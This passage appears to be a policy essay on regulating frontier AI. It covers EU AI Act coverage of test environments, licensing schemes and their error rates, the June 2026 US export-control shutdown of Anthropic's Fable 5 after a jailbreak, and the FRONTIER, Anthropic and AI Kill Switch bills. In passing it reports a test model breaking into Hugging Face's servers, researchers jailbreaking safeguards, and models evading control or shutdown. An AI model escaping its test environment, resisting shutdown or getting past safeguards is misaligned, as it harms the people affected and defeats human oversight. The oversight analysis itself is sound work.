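Both companies have a possible defense. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes AI models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that models in a test environment therefore fall outside the Act, whatever they do there.

The Commission agrees with part of this. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and that the Hugging Face breach was such a case.

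That argument seems a little strained. A company places a model on the market by offering it to somebody, and a model that breaks into another company's servers has not been offered to anyone. Hugging Face is also an American company, which may be why the Commission asked about European victims.

Bloomberg's sources mention a second argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This looks stronger, because parts of the Act plainly apply before release. A provider has to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, and the risks it must assess include those from development. The lawyers could reply that these duties only concern models on their way to the market, but that reading would let a developer keep its most dangerous model in-house indefinitely and owe no safety duties for it.

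The Commission's guidance closes some of that gap. It treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. An unreleased model that a developer relies on to write its chatbot's code might therefore be covered, but one that has only attacked targets in a security test probably would not be.

The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The code the companies signed covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the court sided with the lawyers, the Act would not cover the kind of incident that best justifies regulating developers, and legislators would have to amend it.

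### Principles or a rulebook

Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some merit. The code expands four short duties into 40 pages, which specify multi-factor authentication, 256-bit encryption and the number of samples in a report. A company is free to prove its compliance some other way, but the officials who judge its methods will naturally compare them with the code. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may also shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

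The other view is that the code's drafters left the difficult questions open. Nearly all the exact figures concern deadlines, paperwork and ordinary computer security. For testing and safeguards, the code mostly calls for what is "appropriate" or "state of the art", and its glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of the field, beyond accepted best practice. The standard therefore rises as the science improves, and the largest developers cannot keep it low by all running the same modest tests.

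A signatory may also replace most of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objective. The drafters add that a developer who gets equal or better safety more efficiently deserves recognition for it.

The second view is closer to the truth. The code is exact about reporting and broad about testing, roughly the division that Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024. If anything, it is too loose about how developers set risk tiers, which matters most. Two developers could set different tiers for the same danger, reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models, and both claim to have followed the code. The AI Office could object that one set of tiers was not "appropriate", but it has no figure of its own to cite. A British regulator would have the same difficulty applying the word "intolerable".

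The regime may well become more rule-like. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to make companies apply the code consistently, and each question the taskforce settles leaves other companies less room to interpret the code differently. A harmonized standard would reduce that room further, because developers who followed it would be presumed to comply with the law, giving them a strong reason to follow its text exactly.

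## How licensing would work

Unlike the EU's AI Office, a licensing authority would have to approve a model before its developer could release it. Officials would have more control over dangerous models than under either of the other designs, but their mistakes and delays would also burden developers whose models are safe.

### The company, the training run and the release

Legislators would have to decide what to license. They could license the company, as governments license banks. Officials would look at who runs the developer, how it protects its model files and how it manages risk, and a company that fell short could not build frontier models. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed this kind of license for dominant online platforms, including those that offer generative AI. Licensing companies fits the company-based coverage that Ball and Ramakrishnan favor. It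 could also deal with poor security, which tests of a single model would probably miss, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

Under a training licensing system, a developer needs permission to start a large training run. The requirement applies this early because thieves can steal a model, or it can do harm as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face, before anyone has decided to release it. The drawback is that officials have no model to test yet, so they can judge only the developer's precautions and its forecast of what the model will be able to do.

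With a release license, officials can examine a finished model, so they have much better evidence. But the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months by then, and that use needs no license if the law defines release as access for outsiders.

A government can combine these licenses. It could require a quick security check before training and a full review before the model is widely used inside or outside the company. This would probably catch most of the important problems without making officials guess about a model that does not exist yet.

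### From application to revocation

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a detailed procedure, adapted from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. Suppose the law's threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The developer applies for authorization to train a model. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how capable the model will become as training goes on. Once the regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place, it lets training begin.

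While the model trains, the regulator lists what the developer must demonstrate before release, and the developer proposes experiments for each item. For example, the developer might have to show that the model gives biology graduates no real help in making a pathogen, and might propose an experiment comparing graduates who work with the model to graduates who work without it. Salvador also suggests estimating the model's capabilities at checkpoints during training. If the model is far ahead of the forecast halfway through, officials know that they cannot rely on the forecast for the other half.

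After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies them and compares the results with the list. Somebody then has to decide how convincing the results must be, and that decision may matter more than the choice of tests. In most licensing systems the applicant has to prove its case, so inconclusive evidence means no license. Anthropic's biology tests were inconclusive, so a regulator that required proof of safety would have refused to license the company's models, while one that required proof of danger would have approved them.

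Officials also need a deadline, because a model that waits a year for a decision will no longer be at the frontier. The law has to specify what happens if they miss it. If the application is approved by default, an understaffed regulator will let through models it has not examined, whereas default refusal would let the regulator block a company without making a decision.

A developer that satisfies every item gets what Salvador calls a deployment card. The card sets both the terms of release, such as who may use the model, and the safety measures that must continue afterward.

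Updates complicate any license because a new tool or a round of fine-tuning can change what a model can do. If every change needed approval, developers would be slow to fix faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to let makers of AI medical devices seek advance approval of a plan for future updates. An AI regulator could do the same for routine repairs and require a new application for any update that adds a dangerous capability.

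Renewal after, say, a year would let officials repeat the tests with newer methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Between renewals the regulator would monitor incidents, and it could change the license's conditions or revoke the license if the developer broke them or new evidence appeared. Revocation works when customers use the model through the developer's servers. If the developer has published the model's files for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so there is a case for requiring a higher standard of proof before an open release.

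A developer that disagrees with a licensing decision can appeal to a court or tribunal. The appeal has to be fast to be of much use, because a product will be obsolete if the company has to wait 18 months to win.

### How often a test would be wrong

The following figures are invented. Of 100 models whose developers apply for a license, 5 are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones.

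| | Fail the test | Pass the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe models | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| All models | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

The regulator stops four dangerous models and misses one. It also holds up 9.5 safe models, so the share of failures that are truly dangerous is

4 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 30 percent

The test classifies almost 90 percent of models correctly, but about 70 percent of the models that fail it are safe. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones by so much that a small error rate among them produces most of the failures.

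The regulator delays about 2.4 safe models for each dangerous one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the dangerous model could do and how long the safe ones are delayed. Few people would object to a month's delay if the dangerous model could help start a pandemic. But the test does more harm than good if it delays safe models by a year to prevent a wave of scam emails.

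A second test would clear many of the safe models that fail the first. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, and the regulator refused only models that failed both, it would refuse about one safe model and 3.2 dangerous ones. Roughly 77 percent of refusals would then be correct, but the number of dangerous models that get through would rise from 1 to 1.8. Real tests would also make some of the same mistakes, so the second would be less useful than this.

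Nobody knows how often a licensing authority would misjudge frontier models, and the authority would learn this slowly. At 20 releases a year, reviewing 100 models would take five years. The authority would hear about some of the dangerous models it had approved, but it would seldom find out whether a model it had refused was dangerous, because nobody would have used it.

### The proposals

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* contains the strictest current plan. A developer would need a license to train any model using more than 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for reducing the model's risks and shutting it down. Cloud providers and data centers that can do more than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute license, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need a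 license, although approval would be automatic if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

The compute license would also cover organizations well behind the frontier. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do 10^17 operations a second, enough to require a license, so some universities would need one. A data center of that size would have to run at full capacity for more than three years to complete 10^25 FLOP of training.

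ControlAI would also ban some capabilities outright, including the ability to improve or develop other AI systems. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so a strict reading of that ban would outlaw how those companies work now. ControlAI's American version of the plan would have commissioners from both parties run the agency and let it charge fees to the companies it regulates.

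The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, resembles licensing but would not require a model to pass any test. Developers above the bill's compute threshold would have to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model files on request. They could not release a model unless they complied, and the fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day. A developer that had complied could release a model however bad its test results were. The ban on deployment also covers only access outside the developer's custody.

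The sponsors say they want to give Congress evidence for later decisions. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, less than 2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, though Biometric Update says the fine would hurt even the largest companies. The bill has no standing system for reporting what goes wrong after release. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in the same article, warns that testing before release "is not enough" without such reports.

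*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Beier and MacCarthy (2026), proposes a license for every frontier model. Approved private auditors would supply the evidence, using standards from a neutral technical agency. They would assess only cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. The model would count as approved a set time after the developer submitted an audit, much as an American merger can go ahead if the authorities do not object within the waiting period.

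Amodei says governments should treat frontier models like airplanes and block or reverse the release of any that do not meet high safety standards. Anthropic's June 2026 framework is milder than the comparison suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but a developer under Anthropic's framework would not need a certificate before release. A government agency could step in if:

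- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also offers legislators optional limits on the agency. One would require it to go to court for any remedy, and another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, an official who thought a competent evaluator had missed something serious could do nothing about it.

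OpenAI has moved further from the licensing that its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to a Senate committee in 2023. Its June 2026 blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. Khan concludes that the strength of the requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with evaluations, which is a worry given its small budget.

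| Plan | What needs permission | Main evidence | Who can refuse | If officials run out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Large training runs, large data centers and applications | The developer's risk plan and safety case | The regulator | No deadline given |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release, unless the developer takes part in testing | Government tests | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | No deadline given |
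| Beier and MacCarthy | Every frontier model | An independent audit | A government licensing body | The audit counts as approved |
| Anthropic | Nothing in advance | The developer's reports and an outside evaluation | An agency, on listed grounds and perhaps only through a court | The developer does not have to wait |
| OpenAI, as described by Khan | Nothing beyond taking the test | CAISI's evaluation | Nobody | The developer can release the model |

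Only ControlAI's plan and the Brookings proposal are full licensing schemes, because both would let officials refuse a developer permission even if it had filed all its paperwork.

### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that it had tested for flavor, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required proof that drugs worked.

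Since the 1990s the FDA has been under pressure to decide faster. Drug companies pay it fees, and in return it promises quick decisions. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the targets in 2008 were ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one, and average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies approval regulation, and two colleagues examined how the deadlines had affected drug safety. They found that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline, according to the Harvard News Office (2008). Of 97 drugs approved in the final two months, 14 percent later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others, the trade magazine MM+M reported at the time. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because difficult drugs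 probably take longer to review and are riskier anyway. Carpenter and his colleagues recommended relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

This is a problem for the Brookings plan and OpenAI's. The FDA was not legally required to meet its targets, and officials who were unsure could take longer. Officials would be under much more pressure to finish if a model were released automatically when time ran out. ControlAI's American plan would copy the FDA's fees, and Congress would need to make sure that companies did not get deadlines in return for paying them.

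A license can leave the detailed rules to the operator, as Britain's nuclear licenses do. Nobody may operate a reactor there without a site license from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which attaches 36 standard conditions. Many of these require the operator to make "adequate arrangements" for something, such as training staff or modifying the plant. The operator writes the arrangements, backs them with a safety case and must carry them out. The regulator can also require its consent before specific stages, such as starting up a new reactor.

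A frontier developer could hold one company license on similar terms and need specific consent at only a few points, perhaps before a very large training run, before wide internal use and before release. Legislators would not have to write a test into law that might be out of date by the time it took effect. But the system depends on inspectors who can recognize inadequate arrangements, which would be harder for AI because engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands frontier models. Nuclear operators also plan in decades, so they can tolerate delays that would ruin an AI release.

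Salvador calls the FAA's record remarkable, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American figures leave out the 346 people killed when two of those planes crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software considerably more powerful, and some key FAA engineers did not know. In both 737 MAX crashes, that software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work in 2020.

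An AI regulator would face the same pressure to delegate. It could reasonably let a developer's staff run routine tests, but it should judge any new kind of danger itself. It should also require the developer to report late changes to the model directly to the officials who decide on the license.

### Whether a licensing authority could cope

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* argues that licensing may need a dedicated agency, clear rules on who has to apply and agreed standards for testing, all of which would take months or years to establish. The standards are the hardest to agree on, because a general-purpose model has no stated use to test it against.

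Licensing would be more practical if it covered only a few named dangers. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, for example, does not depend on whether its customers are schools or banks. The small number of frontier models would also help, as would the testing that CAISI and AISI already do on some of them. But officials have no reliable test for loss of control, and until they do, a license could certify only that the developer had looked carefully for that risk.

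A regulator may also fail to use its powers. American law required sponsors of clinical trials to publish their results, but almost 55 percent of the trials in one sample did not comply. Officials could impose fines of thousands of dollars a day but avoided doing so.

Stanford HAI also makes the common argument that licenses protect incumbents, because small companies cannot afford the lawyers and tests that large ones can. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's compulsory audits and evaluations, which she compares to a tollbooth that start-ups meet when they reach the frontier. The usual reply is that any company at the frontier is already rich. Salvador put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, so a $5 million testing bill would have added at most 5 percent.

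That reply addresses fees but not delay. Google can live on income from its other products while officials deliberate, but a start-up with one model may run out of money. Free government testing and a right to have license requests considered in the order they arrive would help. The objection is strongest against a license for AI applications, because it would cover thousands of small companies that have never trained a large model.

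Others worry more about how politicians would use the power to license. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract almost anything from it. Loesel writes that China began with a register of algorithms in 2022, and that its officials later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. A government might first ask about hacking tools and later about a model's opinions on federal policy.

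Amodei acknowledges the danger and would limit the government's authority to four risks, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's framework adds that models with equal capabilities must face the same standards and that developers should get quick court review. Loesel would keep testing voluntary. This would avoid giving the government leverage over developers, but nobody would be able to refuse a dangerous model. The US government also held back models in 2026 without a licensing statute to restrain it.

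### American legal limits

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a federal license could survive a court challenge if Congress drafts it carefully.

One legal challenge to licensing would rest on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are hostile to any rule that requires official permission to speak. The Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI model is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss. They think courts probably won't protect a model's weights, which are numbers that training produces and no human reads. They also expect courts to treat text that a person creates with a model as that person's speech.

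Even if the First Amendment applies, a licensing scheme can be lawful if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. That burden is a bigger problem than Mark and Scher suggest, because much of the appeal of licensing is that the developer has to show its model is safe. If the government instead has to show that the model is dangerous, it will lose whenever the tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's were.

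The government could avoid strict First Amendment review if a court decided that the license regulated how a model behaves and not what it says. But testing whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen is plainly about content, so a court might require a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflict, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. By that reasoning, the risk of a biological attack would probably be enough. Mark and Scher thought some courts might find loss of control too abstract, but they wrote before the break-ins of 2026, which give government lawyers a more concrete example.

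A president could not create a general licensing system by executive order. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and in 2024 courts stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. No existing agency has clear authority over what frontier models can do. According to the Hoover Institution, the executive order of June 2026 expressly provides that it is not to be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Congress could still create a licensing system by passing a law, so the obstacle is political rather than constitutional.

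Even then, slow procedures would remain a problem. Before an agency issues an important rule, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review the draft, the public normally gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Complicated rules can have a 180-day comment period. If the agency wants standard information from ten or more companies, it needs separate approval, which takes about 208 days by Mark and Scher's schedule, plus up to 60 days for the budget office's review.

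Congress could exempt the agency from most of this. Agencies can also skip public comment when they have good cause, and a 2012 government survey found that they had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. Courts read the exception narrowly, but one court allowed it for a 2003 rule on pilots' certificates issued in response to the September 11 attacks.

These delays apply to general rules, so the agency could still decide individual applications quickly. It could keep its rules broad and put the technical detail in each license, as Britain's nuclear regulator can. An American agency would have less freedom to do this, because a court that treated models as speech would want clear standards set in advance. The more precise those standards are, the more often the agency will have to go through the slow process of changing them.

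## Government power to hold back or stop a model

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, to take two of the most capable AI models offline in one evening. It did this without a licensing statute or the slow rulemaking that a licensing agency would need. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since drafted bills that would set a legal procedure for stopping a model.

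### The executive order

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier, on June 2. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a system for reviewing new models. They had to design classified tests of hacking ability, which the NSA's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could help officials choose those partners.

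Section 3 deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. It also rules out any reading that would authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, and that nothing in the order limits how long it can stay with them. Many people had read the order as requiring a 30-day review before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which Trump rejected for fear of stifling innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order also has no rule for what happens if the testers run out of time or disagree with the developer, so on paper the developer can release the model in either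 case.

### The June 12 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

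At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take them down.

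The government's reasons came out mainly through officials and allies. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official complained of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The same article reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking ability. Another official said the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. This last reason differs from the others because a developer can fix a jailbreak but can't secure the government's networks.

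A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same software flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. These are the company's own results, but the government's letter contained no technical findings to compare them with.

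On June 26 Commerce allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the arrangement a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, plus staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes CAISI's view of the old safeguards, the technical case for the shutdown looks weak.

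### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that, unlike ordinary license applications, the letters do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

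According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited two legal provisions. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including Russia and China. It fits badly because the letter also covered foreign nationals from allied countries and identified no military-intelligence use. The second is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

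The government then has to show that an export took place. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive its answers and never see its weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distill the model from its answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program of ordinary software as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code.

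In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more generous to the government. He calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That argument supports blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because they had not traditionally covered it.

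The essay's reading seems stronger for ordinary users, but the government would have a much better case for controlling the weights. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's next release was also restricted, but without an export control letter. The company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it gave access only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI complied but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

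On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch, 12 days after the limited one. Officials declined to publish the voluntary framework they reportedly finished in August under the executive order, so the public cannot see how they choose trusted partners or what a developer has to do before a broad launch.

### Why critics call this licensing

Critics with very different politics have described the result as de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Its main concern is abuse, since secret rules could let a president give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company that had criticized the administration.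 Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the June letter arrived, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls.

*What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the process an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. *Transformer*, which covers AI safety, accepts that licensing may be necessary but argues that this is the worst version, because officials acted after release and without agreed tests or thresholds.

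The shutdown also drew a commercial objection. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and co-author of the Carnegie paper on regulating companies instead of models, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that it had undermined the government's program to sell American AI abroad. Foreign buyers now know that the US government can remove a model overnight.

Defenders of the June controls respond that they were a reluctant last resort against a company that would not take a security problem seriously. Kessler told the House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When asked about writing more rules, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The executive order also makes its review voluntary. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action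 against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The critics' label is still mostly fair. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's voluntary path. A developer that expects the government to block its model for skipping a review will treat the review as compulsory. An ordinary licensing system would at least give the developer an application form, published criteria and a way to appeal.

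As LawAI, a legal research institute, argues, Congress urgently needs to set up a proper statutory framework, whether or not the controls on Fable 5 were wise. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House text defines this as a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

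The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Anthropic was not clearly told any of these in June.

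Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on day 0:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 3 | The Secretary must have sent a copy to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the developer waited until day 10 to ask |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |

If a developer requests the hearing immediately, it gets a decision by day 30, and the provisional order lapses a week later. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. This safeguard is weakened because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also judges the hearing.

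A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the finding, so a Secretary who never published any could avoid the assessment.

Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge examining the evidence. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must move quickly but can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A judge who merely disagreed with the Secretary about the risk would have to leave the order in place.

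Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. A developer that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days would owe up to $450 million for a single continuing violation.

The bill would also partly prevent the government from repeating what it did in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the president tried another way, the developer could ignore the order and sue. But the limit applies only to restrictions based on "imminent catastrophic risk". The June letter cited military intelligence, and the known flaws in Fable 5's safeguards posed a danger far short of 50 casualties. Commerce could send a similar letter about a smaller danger and argue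 that section 8 did not apply. Congress could close this gap by extending section 8 to any restriction based on what a model can do.

Anthropic's main defense in June, that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, might not have helped it much under this bill either. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model, so pointing to GPT-5.5 would not satisfy the exclusion.

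### A judge's order under Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill would make the government go to court before it could stop a model, which was an option in the company's June framework. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend one.

The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report any such danger to the department.

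Requiring a judge's approval is the best protection against the favoritism that critics feared in June, because it would have made the government defend its evidence before anyone lost access. Anthropic has an interest in making itself harder to shut down, as any developer would, but the public also has an interest in having officials explain their decisions.

The drawback of going to court is that it may be too slow. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, as they do in other emergencies. But a judge who knows little about AI and has to choose between two sets of experts on a Friday evening might well wait until Monday. That could be too late if a model were already copying itself across the internet.

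### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, focuses on models that misbehave. It would require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after a "covered incident".

The threshold for an incident is much lower than in the other two bills. An incident occurs if a model's unintended conduct kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also occurs, even without harm, if a model interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides its activity from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. The response must be proportionate. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the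 model or moving customers to an earlier version, and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. This is sensible because a hospital that relies on a model may be safer with a limited version than with none.

The bill requires an incident to have happened first, so the Secretary could not use it to stop a dangerous release. It would not have covered Fable 5, since a user tricking a model into helping with a hack is not on its list of incidents. The bill could also be slow, because developers have 15 days to report an incident.

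Once the Secretary issues an order, the developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must comply in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days and, unlike under the FRONTIER Act, need not wait for a final order first. Disobeying an order would cost up to $20 million a day.

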